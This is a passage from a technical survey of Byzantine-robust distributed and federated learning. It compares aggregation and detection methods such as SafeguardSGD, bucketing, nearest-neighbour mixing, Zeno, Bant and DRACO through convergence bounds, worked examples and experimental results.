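The bounds for momentum and SafeguardSGD look different partly because Karimireddy and colleagues use ε for the squared gradient norm, while Allen-Zhu and colleagues use it for the norm itself. To reach a gradient norm of ε, momentum needs about σ²·(α + 1/m)/ε⁴ rounds, and SafeguardSGD needs about V²·(α² + 1/m)/ε⁴. The table uses m = 100, ε = 0.01 and σ = V = 1, and omits constants and logarithms.

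| Fraction of bad workers α | α + 1/m | Rounds with momentum | α² + 1/m | Rounds with SafeguardSGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1 million | 0.01 | 1 million |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 million | 0.0101 | 1.01 million |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 11 million | 0.02 | 2 million |

The difference between α and α² comes from the assumptions about noise, as it does in convex problems. If only the variance is bounded, the server can't distinguish a rare but very large honest gradient from one sent by a bad worker.

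The median-filtered mean of Dorfman and colleagues never expels a worker permanently, yet under bounded noise it gives the same dependence on α² + 1/m as SafeguardSGD. This is evidence that the dependence comes from the bounded-noise assumption, not from the choice between detection and aggregation.

Setting σ and V to the same value favours SafeguardSGD, because V is never smaller than σ and can be much larger. At α = 0.1, SafeguardSGD's bound is lower only if V is less than about 2.3 times σ. That condition is plausible when the noise is spread evenly over many parameters, since the total length of the error then hardly varies. The condition fails when rare samples cause large errors. In the earlier example, where an honest worker's error is usually 1 but is 100 once in 10,000 samples, σ² is about 2 and V² is 10,000. Momentum then needs 22 million rounds, and SafeguardSGD needs 20 billion.

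The momentum theorem and SafeguardSGD also give different kinds of guarantees. The momentum theorem bounds an expected average and does not rule out the model ending up near a saddle point. SafeguardSGD's result holds with high probability, and with added noise and d times as many rounds it also guarantees approximate local minima. SafeguardSGD tolerates any α below one half, while the proof for centered clipping covers α only up to 0.1. Allen-Zhu and colleagues therefore say the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

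### A direct test, and the replies

Karimireddy and colleagues compared SafeguardSGD with centered clipping on CIFAR-10, using ten workers, four of them Byzantine. The Byzantine workers behaved normally until a chosen round, either the first or the 2,000th, and then sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 10^8. SafeguardSGD averages a round's gradients before it removes the workers it has just marked as Byzantine, so it used these vectors once. With a learning rate of 0.1, that step changed a typical weight by about two million, and training never recovered. Centered clipping with a radius of 100 withstood the attack even without momentum, because four workers out of ten can move its aggregate by at most 40, whatever they send.

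The attack exploits a flaw in the published algorithm that is easy to repair. The operator can choose a value for V and add the per-round check that Allen-Zhu and colleagues suggest, which the server must run before taking the step, as in ByzantineSGD. The test omitted this check and used only an attack that any limit on vector size would stop. It therefore doesn't show which method copes better with small, persistent biases, which both groups designed their memory to handle.

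Karimireddy and colleagues raise three further objections. The SafeguardSGD paper has at least a partial reply to each.

| Objection | Reply | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Noise must never exceed V, which rules out even Gaussian noise | The results still hold, up to logarithms, if large errors are as rare as under Gaussian noise | Noise with heavier tails |
| Permanent removal is risky, and resets make the result depend on the window length | The proof allows resets, and the same window lengths worked against every attack tested | The experiments tried few window lengths |
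| The operator must tune the thresholds for each attack | The later version sets them automatically from the distances between workers | The formula contains a constant chosen for the gradients of the tested network |

The tuning objection applied to the first version of SafeguardSGD, which used different thresholds against different attacks. An operator can't do this in practice, since an attacker may change its method after the tuning. Centered clipping has a similar weakness in principle, because its theory ties the clipping radius to the noise level, but Karimireddy and colleagues could use a radius of 100 in nearly all their experiments.

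### Workers that switch between honest and bad

Worker momentum relies on honest workers staying honest, so an attacker who moves from worker to worker can keep many running averages biased at once. Dorfman and colleagues designed DynaBRO for this situation. It replaces averaging over many rounds with occasional large batches within a round.

Large batches in every round would solve the problem but cost far too much. DynaBRO gets most of their benefit by choosing the batch size at random. In each round the server draws a number J, which is 1 with probability one half, 2 with probability one quarter, and so on. Every worker then computes 2^J gradients at the current model. If J is 3, for example, the server applies a robust rule three times: to the workers' first gradients, to their averages over four gradients, and to their averages over all eight. Writing A(n) for the aggregate of averages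 over n gradients, the server uses

A(1) + 8·(A(8) − A(4))

as its gradient. In general the second term is 2^J·(A(2^J) − A(2^{J−1})), and the server leaves it out if 2^J exceeds T.

The factor 2^J exactly offsets the probability of drawing J. On average, the corrections therefore add up to

A(1) + (A(2) − A(1)) + (A(4) − A(2)) + …,

where everything cancels except the last term. For T = 10,000, the last term is the aggregate of averages over 8,192 gradients, in which honest noise is about 90 times smaller than in a single gradient. Bad workers have correspondingly less room to add a bias. Yet a worker computes only about 13 gradients per round on average, because large batches are rare. The disadvantages are a somewhat higher variance and an uneven workload, since a worker must occasionally compute thousands of gradients before the next step.

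If the set of bad workers changes between rounds, the change does no harm, because the server uses only gradients from the current round. But a worker that turns bad during a round could create a large difference between two aggregates, which the server multiplies by 1,024 if J is 10. DynaBRO checks whether the difference is small enough to be noise from honest workers and uses A(1) alone if it isn't. The check requires bounded noise and a known V. With this check, the method keeps nearly the usual convergence rate as long as the number of rounds with such a mid-round change is at most of order √T. Beyond that, the error grows in proportion to the number of affected rounds.

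A second version adjusts its step size automatically, so the operator doesn't need to know α or how fast the gradient varies. It tolerates fewer changes, and Dorfman and colleagues leave open whether this loss can be avoided.

They compared the random batches with worker momentum on MNIST, giving each method the same total number of gradient computations. Eight of 17 workers reversed their gradients, and the attacker picked a new set of eight at random every K rounds. The server used a trimmed mean.

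- The random batches gave stable accuracy for every K from 5 upwards.
- Momentum with β = 0.9, which averages about ten rounds, still worked well at K = 20 but got worse with faster changes.
- With β = 0.99, which averages about 100 rounds, momentum already failed at K = 100.

In a second test, on CIFAR-10, each of 25 workers could turn bad at random for a fixed number of rounds. When a worker had a 1% chance per round of turning bad for ten rounds, about 9% were bad at any time, and momentum with β = 0.9 did slightly better than the random batches. When the bad periods lasted 50 rounds, or the chance rose to 5%, about a third were bad on average and sometimes more than half, and the random batches did much better than momentum. None of these experiments included the check for changes within a round, so they test the random batches but not the complete method.

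### Workers that are often absent

Federated learning raises a related problem, because the server usually contacts only some of the workers in each round. Even if bad workers are a small minority overall, they can be a majority of those contacted. If 20 of 100 workers are bad and the server picks ten at random, bad workers will be the majority in about 40 of every 10,000 rounds. No aggregation rule that uses only those ten workers' vectors can be relied on in such a round.

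*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) solves this by having the server keep the last momentum it received from every worker. In each round the server aggregates the new vectors together with the stored ones, so vectors from bad workers remain a minority. A stored vector gets less weight the longer its worker goes without sending a new one. The method, DeMoA, needs no extra communication, but the server must store one model-sized vector per worker, and the steps must be small enough for old momentum to remain useful. In experiments on CIFAR-10 where 20% of workers were bad and the server contacted only 10% of all workers per round, DeMoA reached the best accuracy, while existing methods failed.

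DeMoA assumes that each worker is either honest or bad throughout, so it doesn't replace DynaBRO. If a worker recovers from a fault, its stored momentum may still distort the server's aggregate until the worker takes part again.

*Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (Malinovskii, 2026) describes another solution, Byz-VR-MARINA-PP. It extends the variance-reduced method to partial participation by clipping the differences between successive gradients, so even a majority of bad workers can change the server's estimate by only a limited amount in one round. Otsuka and colleagues object that the method needs large batches or full gradients, which are inefficient in deep learning.

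## Robust aggregation when workers hold different data

The methods described so far assume that all honest workers draw from the same data, so that their gradients differ only by noise. Data held by phones, hospitals and companies rarely fits this assumption. When the data differ, each honest worker i has its own objective f_i, and the server tries to minimise f, the average of these objectives. Averaging over many rounds reduces the noise but not the differences between the f_i.

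Differences between workers' data undermine detection by drift. In the ByzantineSGD example, an honest hospital with unusual patients drifted from the median as steadily as a biased worker, and the server expelled it. The server could raise its limit to spare such workers. But if an honest gradient can differ from the average by G in every round, the limit on a sum over T rounds must be at least about GT. A bad worker can then add an error of G in every round without crossing the limit, however long training lasts. With equal data, the average error it could add per round shrank like 1/√T.

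### Two ways for honest workers to differ

Ruan and colleagues describe the differences with two constants, G and B, which must satisfy

(1/(m − b)) · Σ_{i honest} ‖∇f_i(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ G² + B²·‖∇f(x)‖² for every x.

Suppose two honest workers have the objectives ½(x − 1)² and ½(x + 1)², which are minimized at x = 1 and x = −1 respectively. Their gradients are x − 1 and x + 1. The average gradient is x, and each worker's gradient differs from it by 1 at every x, so G = 1 and B = 0.

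Suppose instead that the objectives are ¼x² and ¾x². The gradients are 0.5x and 1.5x, the average is again x, and each gradient is 0.5·|x| away from it, so G = 0 and B = 0.5. Both objectives are minimized at x = 0 but differ in steepness. Since the distance grows without limit as |x| grows, no constant G could bound it alone. Ruan and colleagues note that the older condition, which has only G, fails even for simple least-squares regression.

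G can also be zero when the model has enough parameters to fit every honest worker's data perfectly, because all honest gradients then vanish at the same point.

### A limit on every method

A strange vector may come from an attacker or from an honest worker with rare and valuable data, and the server cannot tell which. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that, because of this ambiguity, for any method there are honest objectives on which the squared gradient norm stays at least of order αG², however long the method runs. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives a version of the proof that is easy to follow using an example with 20 workers, four of them bad.

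| | Workers 17 to 20 are Byzantine | Workers 1 to 4 are Byzantine |
|---|---|---|
| Honest objectives | ½x² for all 16 | ½x² for 12, ½(x − 4)² for four |
| Best x | 0 | 1 |
| G² | 0 | 3 |

In both situations, workers 1 to 16 send x and workers 17 to 20 send x − 4 in every round, so the server receives identical messages. Its answer is therefore at least 0.5 away from the best x in one of the two situations, and the squared gradient in that situation is at least 0.25. In general, the construction gives a squared gradient of at least ¼·G²·b/(m − 2b).

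Using workers' past messages doesn't help here, unlike in the earlier example where bad workers took turns imitating a rare honest gradient. Each worker's message is the same function of x in every round, so its past messages add no information beyond what a single message provides.

### How accurate a rule can be

When workers hold different data, the robustness coefficient κ is the main measure of an aggregation rule. Allouah and colleagues, who introduced it, call a rule κ-robust if its squared error is at most κ times the honest vectors' average squared distance from their mean. This bound must hold for any vectors and any choice of the m − b honest workers.

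No rule can beat the floor of b/(m − 2b), as a case with m = 20 and b = 4 illustrates. Sixteen workers send 0 and four send 1. If the four ones are Byzantine, the honest vectors all agree, so the bound on the rule's error is zero and it must output 0. If four of the zeros are Byzantine instead, the honest average is 0.25 and the honest vectors' mean squared distance from it is 0.1875. The rule receives the same vectors and still outputs 0, so its squared error is 0.0625, which is 1/3 of that spread and equals b/(m − 2b).

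Allouah and colleagues proved upper bounds for the common rules. In *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026) added an upper bound for the Huber estimator, a relative of centered clipping that treats nearby vectors as an average would and distant ones as a geometric median would. In the table, r stands for b/(m − 2b).

| Rule | Proven bound on κ | m = 20, b = 4 |
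|---|---|---|
| Krum variant | 6(1 + r) | 8 |
| Geometric median, coordinate-wise median | 4(1 + r)² | 7.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 6r(1 + r) | 2.7 |
| Huber estimator | 2b/(m − 3b) | 1 |
| Floor for any rule | r | 0.33 |

The Krum variant scores each vector using one more neighbour than the original does. Its bound of 8 is 24 times the floor.

The weakness of Krum and the medians is most obvious when very few workers are Byzantine. Suppose 500 honest workers send −1, another 500 send +1, and a single Byzantine worker sends +1. Krum and both medians output +1, although the honest average is 0, so their κ is at least 1, while the floor is about 0.001. The trimmed mean drops one value from each end and outputs about 0.001.

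### An attack that copies an honest worker

Rules of this kind can fail on unequal data even when every worker is honest. The same failure occurred earlier when each worker used a single image per round, and larger batches fixed it. Larger batches can't fix the failure on unequal data, because a worker that holds only sevens sends a gradient computed only from sevens, whatever the batch size.

Karimireddy and colleagues also designed an attack, called mimic, in which all bad workers copy one honest worker. Every vector the server receives is then a genuine gradient, so the server cannot detect the copies by testing whether each vector is plausible. With 20 honest workers and five bad workers copying one of them, the copied worker's gradient makes up 24% of the total instead of 5%.

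They tested both problems on MNIST, sorting the images by digit before splitting them among the workers. The test without attackers used 20 workers and made some digits much rarer than others. The table shows accuracy in per cent with and without their remedy, which averages random pairs of vectors before aggregation.

| Rule | No attackers | With pairs | Mimic attack | With pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
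| Average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centered clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

When the workers held similar data, every rule stayed above 90% accuracy under the mimic attack. When the data was unequal, plain averaging did best against this attack, because the attack only gives one honest worker too much weight.

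### Bucketing

The remedy is called bucketing. In every round the server does the following:

1. It puts the m vectors in random order.
2. It divides them into buckets of s vectors and averages each bucket.
3. It applies a robust rule to the m/s averages.

Mixing the workers' data in this way makes the inputs to the rule more alike. On average, the squared distance between two clean buckets is s times smaller than between two honest workers. The server also reshuffles in every round, so an unusual worker keeps being grouped with different workers, and its data regularly influence the result.

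Bucketing also lets each bad worker corrupt the average of a whole bucket. With 20 workers, four of them bad, buckets of two give ten averages, of which up to four are bad, so the share of bad inputs can double from 20% to 40%. The theorem by Karimireddy and colleagues therefore limits the bucket size s to the largest bad share the aggregation rule can tolerate, divided by α, the share of bad workers. The medians tolerate just under one half, which allows s = 2 in this example. For Krum the theorem assumes less than a quarter, which leaves s = 1, meaning no averaging. The mimic test also had 20% bad workers but used s = 2, so the theorem did not cover Krum's improvement to 53.2%.

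Within these limits, bucketing reduces the expected squared error of Krum and the geometric median to order α times the honest spread, the best possible order. It adds only on the order of md operations at the server and leaves the aggregation rule with fewer vectors to process.

Allouah and colleagues object that the improvement holds only on average over the shuffles. For example, if eight honest workers send −1, and eight honest workers and four bad ones send +1, the median of the 20 numbers is 1, while the honest average is 0. With buckets of two, the median of the ten bucket averages is 0 in about 92% of shuffles. But in about one shuffle in 600, every bucket contains two equal numbers and the median is still 1. A run of 10,000 rounds would include about 17 such rounds, which Allouah and colleagues regard as the attackers' best opportunity.

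### Momentum on unequal data

The theorem in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* covers only workers with the same data distribution. When workers hold different data, the honest workers' running averages stay apart, because momentum reduces the noise but does not reduce G². The paper lists this case as future work.

Allouah and colleagues extended the analysis a year later by replacing the largest distance between honest vectors used in that framework with the average spread used to define κ. Any κ-robust rule also satisfies the older condition, with λ = √(κ/2).

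How much the server has to compute depends on the aggregation rule. Minimum diameter averaging was impractical in the earlier example with 100 workers, but when four of 20 workers are bad, it has to search only 4,845 groups of 16.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues replace the random bucketing procedure with a deterministic one. The server replaces each vector with the average of the m − b vectors nearest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule to the m averages.

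In the Krum example the honest workers sent 0.7, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6, and the Byzantine worker sent 10. The five numbers nearest to any honest one, counting itself, are the five honest numbers, so mixing replaces each of them with their average, 1.14. The 10 becomes 3.0, and Krum or the median returns 1.14. An attacker that sends 1.7 instead does better, because three of the six mixed numbers become 1.34, but the output still lies between 1.14 and 1.34.

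In the example with −1 and +1, mixing changes every +1 to 0.5 and every −1 to 0. The median is then 0.5, so the squared error falls from 1 to 0.25. Bucketing usually does better against this attack, but mixing gives the same result in every round.

If a rule has coefficient κ, mixing gives it a coefficient of at most

(8b/(m − b)) · (κ + 1).

This is a large improvement when few workers are bad. For the Krum variant with 100 workers, the bound falls from 6.1 to 0.57 when one worker is bad, and it improves only if at most nine are bad. In the example with four bad workers among 20, the bound rises from 8 to 18, so the theorem guarantees no gain there. The guarantee has the best possible order, but its constant is too large for the fractions of bad workers that most experiments use.

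The measured gains are much larger than the bounds suggest. Allouah and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them bad, using momentum of 0.9 and a very uneven mix of digits at each worker. They tried five attacks, including mimic and small shifts within the honest spread. The table shows each method's lowest accuracy (%) over the five attacks. Training without bad workers reached 98.0%.

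| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Mixing did not fail badly against any attack, but it did worse than the alternatives in some comparisons. Under small shifts, the geometric median reached 92.0% alone and 81.3% with mixing. Under reversed gradients, it reached 91.3% with bucketing and 86.3% with mixing.

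With bucketing, the trimmed mean and the median gave identical results because they became the same rule. Seventeen workers in buckets of two make nine averages, up to four of which may be bad. Trimming four values from each end leaves only the middle one, which is the median.

### A cheaper version of mixing

Mixing requires the distances between all pairs of vectors, which takes on the order of m²d operations. *Fault Tolerant ML* (Dahan and Levy, 2024) avoids this by running a robust rule first, then averaging the m − b vectors closest to its output. Finding these vectors takes only m distances and a sort.

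In both examples, the result is the same as with mixing. In the Krum example, the median is 1.2, and the five numbers closest to it average 1.14. In the example with −1 and +1, the median is 1, and the 16 numbers closest to it are twelve +1s and four −1s, which average 0.5. The proven coefficient, 16α(1 + κ), has the same form but a larger constant.

| Method | Server's work per round, in order of magnitude |
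|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean | md log m |
| Krum | m²d |
| Minimum diameter averaging | m²d, plus a search through all groups of m − b |
| Bucketing | md, plus the rule on m/s vectors |
| Nearest-neighbour mixing | m²d, plus the rule on m vectors |
| Dahan and Levy's method | md + m log m, plus the rule on m vectors |

Dahan and Levy list bucketing at m²d as well. This seems too high, because each vector enters only one average.

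### The error that remains

How close to a minimum can training get with a rule of a given κ? In April 2026, Ruan and colleagues answered this with upper and lower bounds that match. If the server aggregates fresh gradients, the squared gradient norm ends up of order

κ(σ² + G²) / (1 − κB²).

With worker momentum the noise term disappears, which leaves

κG² / (1 − κB²).

The honest vectors' spread is at most σ² + G² + B²·‖∇f‖², so the squared error of the aggregate is at most κ times that. Training can stall once the error is as large in norm as the true gradient, because the error can then cancel the gradient. Setting ‖∇f‖² equal to this bound on the squared error and solving for ‖∇f‖² gives the first expression.

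This also explains why κB² must be below 1. If G and σ are zero, the error can be as large as √κ·B times the gradient. If that factor reaches 1, the error can cancel the gradient anywhere, even far from the minimum, and training may make no progress.

In the example with m = 20 and b = 4, a rule at the floor of 1/3 would allow B² up to 3. At that limit, honest gradients differ from their average by 1.7 times its length. This happens, for example, when two workers have gradients −0.7x and 2.7x, and the first points opposite to the average. If the Krum variant is only as good as its proven bound of 8, B² must stay below 0.125. Two workers with gradients 0.5x and 1.5x have B² = 0.25, so the guarantee does not cover even this mild difference.

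The next table shows the remaining squared gradient norm for G² = 1, σ² = 4 and B² = 0.1, calculated from each rule's proven bound, with constants dropped.

| Rule | κ | Without momentum | With momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor for any rule | 0.33 | 1.7 | 0.34 |
| Huber estimator | 1 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.7 | 18 | 3.6 |
| Krum variant | 8 | 200 | 40 |

Here momentum reduces the error by a factor of five whatever the rule, while the choice of rule matters far more.

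For the lower bound, Ruan and colleagues construct a rule that always errs in a harmful direction, by the full amount κ permits. Better analysis therefore could not improve the guarantee for κ-robust rules in general. A particular rule may still do better, but none can exceed the limit for all methods, which Gaucher and colleagues quote as b/m ≤ 1/(2 + B²). In the example, this gives B² ≤ 3, the same limit as for a rule at the floor.

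If G is zero, the remaining error with momentum is also zero, and training can converge fully despite the bad workers. Karimireddy and colleagues proved the first result of this kind, for small enough B. As the model approaches the common minimum, the honest gradients become more alike and harmful vectors stand out. The aggregation rule must adapt to this shrinking spread, which a κ-robust rule does by definition. Centered clipping with a fixed radius does not adapt, and Karimireddy and colleagues left open how to design a radius that adjusts itself.

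Experiments by Ruan and colleagues agree with the formulas. They trained a network on MNIST with 17 honest workers that held very different digits. They used 64 images per round, which keeps gradient noise low. Momentum then made almost no difference, and the robust rules did worse than plain averaging with or without it. In tests with four bad workers, noisy gradients and unequal data, momentum always helped, but the results never matched those from training on the honest workers alone. The same was true on CIFAR-10.

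### Faster methods from the theory of inexact gradients

Gaucher and colleagues showed in February 2026 that researchers need not prove each of these results from scratch. A κ-robust rule applied to workers that satisfy the (G, B) condition gives the server a gradient whose squared error is at most κG² + κB²·‖∇f‖². Existing theorems about descent with such inexact gradients therefore apply directly. For μ-strongly convex objectives and exact local gradients, ordinary gradient descent reaches an error in f of order κG²/(μ(1 − κB²)).

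They use the connection to speed up training. Gradient descent needs a number of rounds proportional to L/μ, where L again bounds how fast the gradient of f can change. Their accelerated method needs a number proportional to √(L/μ) and leaves an error of the same order. If L/μ is 100, this cuts the rounds by a factor of about ten.

In exchange, the method tolerates fewer bad workers or smaller differences between honest ones. The product κB² must be below about √(μ/L), which is 0.1 here, instead of below 1. For 20 workers with four bad and an aggregation rule with the smallest possible κ, the limit on B² drops from 3 to about 0.3. Earlier analyses of acceleration required the product to be below μ/L, or 0.01. It is unclear whether acceleration needs a stricter condition than ordinary descent.

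Gaucher and colleagues also report an error in the earlier accelerated method of Shi and colleagues. They say that the original analysis of the error from aggregation holds only if L/μ is bounded, and that a corrected proof exists but was not yet public.

Another method gives the server an approximation of the objective, built from a small dataset or from one trusted worker's loss. In each round, the server corrects the approximation using the robust aggregate and minimises the result without contacting the workers. The number of rounds is proportional to Δ/μ, where Δ bounds the difference in curvature between the approximation and f. When all datasets hold n samples each from the same distribution, Δ can be about √n times smaller than L.

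In a test of logistic regression on MNIST with 40 honest workers and one bad one, these methods were much faster than gradient descent. The accelerated versions tolerated fewer bad workers than the others, as the theory predicts.

### Performance on new data

Byzantine workers can also do more harm than poisoned data to performance on new data, according to the bounds by Boudou and colleagues described at the outset. The difference grows quickly as b approaches m/2. With 20 workers, going from eight bad ones to nine raises the bound by 50% for Byzantine workers and by 23% for poisoning.

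### Misjudging the number of bad workers

Most of these methods require b as an input, and operators can only guess it. Guessing too high reduces accuracy. Ruan and colleagues cite a result by Yang and colleagues (2025) that a rule built to withstand b bad workers can have a squared error of b/(m − b) times the spread even when all workers are honest.

If 16 of 20 workers send 0 and four send 1, a rule built to tolerate b = 4 Byzantine workers must output 0, in case the ones are Byzantine. If all 20 workers are honest, the true average is 0.2 and the squared error is a quarter of the variance among their values. For a rule built for b = 9, the same problem arises with 11 zeros and nine ones, and the squared error is 82% of the variance. Momentum reduces the variance, and therefore this error, when workers hold equal data, but the error is permanent when their data differ.

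Underestimating the number of bad workers can be much worse than overestimating it. If the server trims the four largest and four smallest numbers but five workers send enormous ones, one enormous number remains among the 12 that the server averages, and it can shift the average by any amount.

Mixing also makes underestimating b dangerous for rules that don't otherwise depend on it. The median, for example, needs no estimate of b and withstands any number of bad workers below half. But suppose the server mixes on the assumption that two of 20 workers are bad when four are. It replaces each vector with an average of 18 vectors, and since only 16 workers are honest, every average includes at least two bad vectors. Taking the median of these averages offers no protection. The method of Dahan and Levy has the same weakness because it also averages m − b vectors. An operator who is unsure of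 b should therefore guess high and accept the loss of accuracy.

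## Detection by test data, repeated computation and statistical tests

Drift records and robust aggregation both need an honest majority, because the server can judge the workers' vectors only by comparing them with each other. A server with some trustworthy data of its own can judge each vector separately. In the earlier example, where two equal groups reported x + 1 and x − 1, a small sample of such data would let the server tell which group to believe.

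### Trying out each gradient on test data

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, have the server test every gradient before using it. Once all the gradients have arrived, the server draws a few samples of its own and gives each gradient g the score

f_r(x) − f_r(x − ηg) − ρ‖g‖²,

where f_r is the average loss on those samples. The first two terms give the amount by which a step using g would lower that loss. The last term, with a small constant ρ, penalises long vectors. The server discards the c gradients with the lowest scores and averages the rest, where c must be at least b. Bad workers can't tailor their vectors to the test samples, because the server draws the samples afterwards.

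Suppose f(x) = ½x², the model is at x = 1 and the step size is 0.1. One honest worker sends the true gradient, 1, and two bad workers send −1. The median is −1, which would move the model away from the minimum. Without the penalty, the honest gradient scores 0.095 and the other two score −0.105, so with c = 2 the server uses only the honest one.

Zeno keeps no record of earlier steps, so evidence against a worker never builds up. This is probably why it did badly against small shifts in the SafeguardSGD experiments. A slightly shifted gradient still lowers the loss on a few test images, often by as much as an honest worker's gradient.

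The extra work for the server is modest. With 20 workers and four test samples, the server evaluates the loss of the current model and 20 trial models on each sample, which makes 84 evaluations per round. Xie and colleagues note that this is less work than a single worker does. In their experiments, each worker computed gradients on 100 images.

In experiments with Zeno, 20 workers trained a small network on CIFAR-10, and some of them used false labels or reversed their gradients. With 12 bad workers, Zeno was the only method that converged in every test, though more slowly than training without an attack. With eight, plain averaging also did well against reversed gradients.

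The theorem for Zeno bounds the average squared gradient norm by a term of order 1/√T plus

2σ²·(c − b + 1)(m − b)/(m − c)².

The second term doesn't shrink as training continues. With 12 bad workers out of 20, it is 0.25σ² if the server discards exactly 12 gradients and 5σ² if it discards 16.

In *Bant* (AAAI 2026), Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues report an error in the proof, which treats the test loss at the new model as an unbiased estimate of the true loss. The server has already used the same samples to choose which gradients to average, so the new model's test loss tends to be lower than its true loss. The error also undermines the conclusion of Xie and colleagues that a single test sample is enough in theory.

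### Trust scores and a Byzantine majority

Molodtsov and colleagues keep the trial steps but replace Zeno's cut-off with weights. In their method, Bant, the server keeps a fixed set of N trusted samples. In each round it does the following:

1. It measures how much each gradient would lower the loss on the trusted samples, and counts any increase as zero.
2. It divides each worker's figure by the total, which gives the worker's share.
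3. It moves each worker's trust score part of the way from its old value towards this share.
4. It ignores every gradient that would raise the trial loss and adds up the others, weighted by trust score.

Suppose three workers start with equal scores, and their gradients would change the trial loss by −0.09, −0.01 and +0.10. Their shares are 0.9, 0.1 and 0. If the scores move halfway toward these shares, they become 0.62, 0.22 and 0.17. The server ignores the last worker in this round, but that worker's score stays above zero, so an honest worker isn't excluded for long because of one unlucky batch.

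Bant tolerates a Byzantine majority. Its theorem requires only one honest worker in each round, and the server doesn't need to know b. But the server must hold clean data, and the workers' data must be similar enough that the squared distance between each honest gradient and the average is at most G² + B²·‖∇f(x)‖², with B² no larger than 1/12. The squared gradient norm then settles at order G² + 1/N, up to logarithmic factors. Robust aggregation with momentum leaves an error of order κG², so its guarantee is better when the workers' data differ and few workers are bad.

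The theorem for Bant also requires a convex trial loss. A variant called AutoBant avoids this restriction by searching in every round for the weights that minimize the trial loss after the step. Another variant, SimBant, compares the model's outputs after each worker's step with its outputs after a step along the server's own gradient.

Molodtsov and colleagues tested the methods on heart recordings from five hospitals, each with 10,000 to 20,000 records. The trial data were 100 recordings from a public dataset, so the hospitals didn't have to share any of their own. The table gives the F1-score for detecting atrial fibrillation. This score combines precision and recall, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

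| Method | No attack | False labels, 3 of 5 bad | Random gradients, 3 of 5 | Reversed gradients, 4 of 5 | Small shifts, 2 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bant | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| SimBant | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| AutoBant | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Zeno | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| SafeguardSGD | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Centered clipping with mixing | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.59 |

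SafeguardSGD and centered clipping assume an honest majority, so their failures with three or four bad hospitals were expected. Bant still did best in the last column, which is a fairer comparison. AutoBant, the variant whose guarantee covers neural networks, lost most of its accuracy when labels were false.

The main objection to all these methods is that clean data may not exist. Ruan and colleagues leave trust scores out of their analysis for this reason. The problem is worse for Zeno when workers hold different data, because the server then needs a sample that represents all the workers' data. Molodtsov and colleagues consider this requirement unrealistic in federated learning, whose purpose is to keep data with its owners.

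### DRACO, which repeats every computation

Two honest workers that compute a gradient on the same samples at the same parameters get the same vector. Any difference proves that at least one of them is faulty, so the server doesn't have to separate bias from sampling noise. *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) uses this to recover the exact sum of the gradients in every round.

Suppose there are 15 workers, at most two of them bad, and the server wants gradients for 15 batches of data. In ordinary training each worker would process one batch. In DRACO the server forms three groups of five workers and gives each group five of the batches. Every member of a group computes the gradients for all five batches and sends their sum, and the server accepts the sum that most of the group sent. Even if both bad workers are in the same group, the other three outvote them. The workers compute 75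 batch gradients per round instead of 15.

Chen, Wang and colleagues prove that, in general, a scheme needs at least 2b + 1 copies of every gradient to guarantee recovering the exact sum from one set of messages. They also give a version without separate groups, in which each worker sends a combination of the gradients from 2b + 1 neighbouring batches and the server finds the bad workers by solving linear equations.

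Repeated computation produces the same model as training without an attack, so any existing convergence proof still applies, whatever the optimizer. This holds for any α below one half, but the extra computation soon cancels the benefit of parallel work. With 100 workers, ten of them bad, each gradient must be computed 21 times, so the team does only as much useful work as about five honest workers. The ByzantineSGD bound, with constants dropped, gives the same team the noise level of 50 honest workers.

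The measured slowdown can be smaller than the overhead suggests. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-152, a large image-recognition network, on 45 rented machines, five of which sent a constant vector. These are the average times per round, in seconds:

| Method | Computing gradients | Communication | Encoding and decoding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.6 | 28.0 | 0.1 | 29.7 |
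| DRACO, majority vote | 20.8 | 39.4 | 8.0 | 68.2 |
| Geometric median | 1.7 | 39.7 | 212.3 | 253.8 |

Computing the gradients took about 13 times as long as with plain averaging, but a whole round took only 2.3 times as long because communication took up most of the time. DRACO was much faster than the geometric median, but mainly because that median was slow to compute. The experiments didn't include rules that are faster to compute, such as the trimmed mean.

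### Reactive redundancy, which repeats work on suspicion

The server needs 2b + 1 copies of a gradient to correct an error but only b + 1 to detect one, since at least one of b + 1 workers is honest. *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning* (Gupta and Vaidya, 2019) therefore has the server request b + 1 copies at first. If the copies disagree, b more workers repeat the computation, and a majority vote identifies the workers that sent wrong gradients. The server removes those workers, so it needs the extra copies in at most b rounds of the run.

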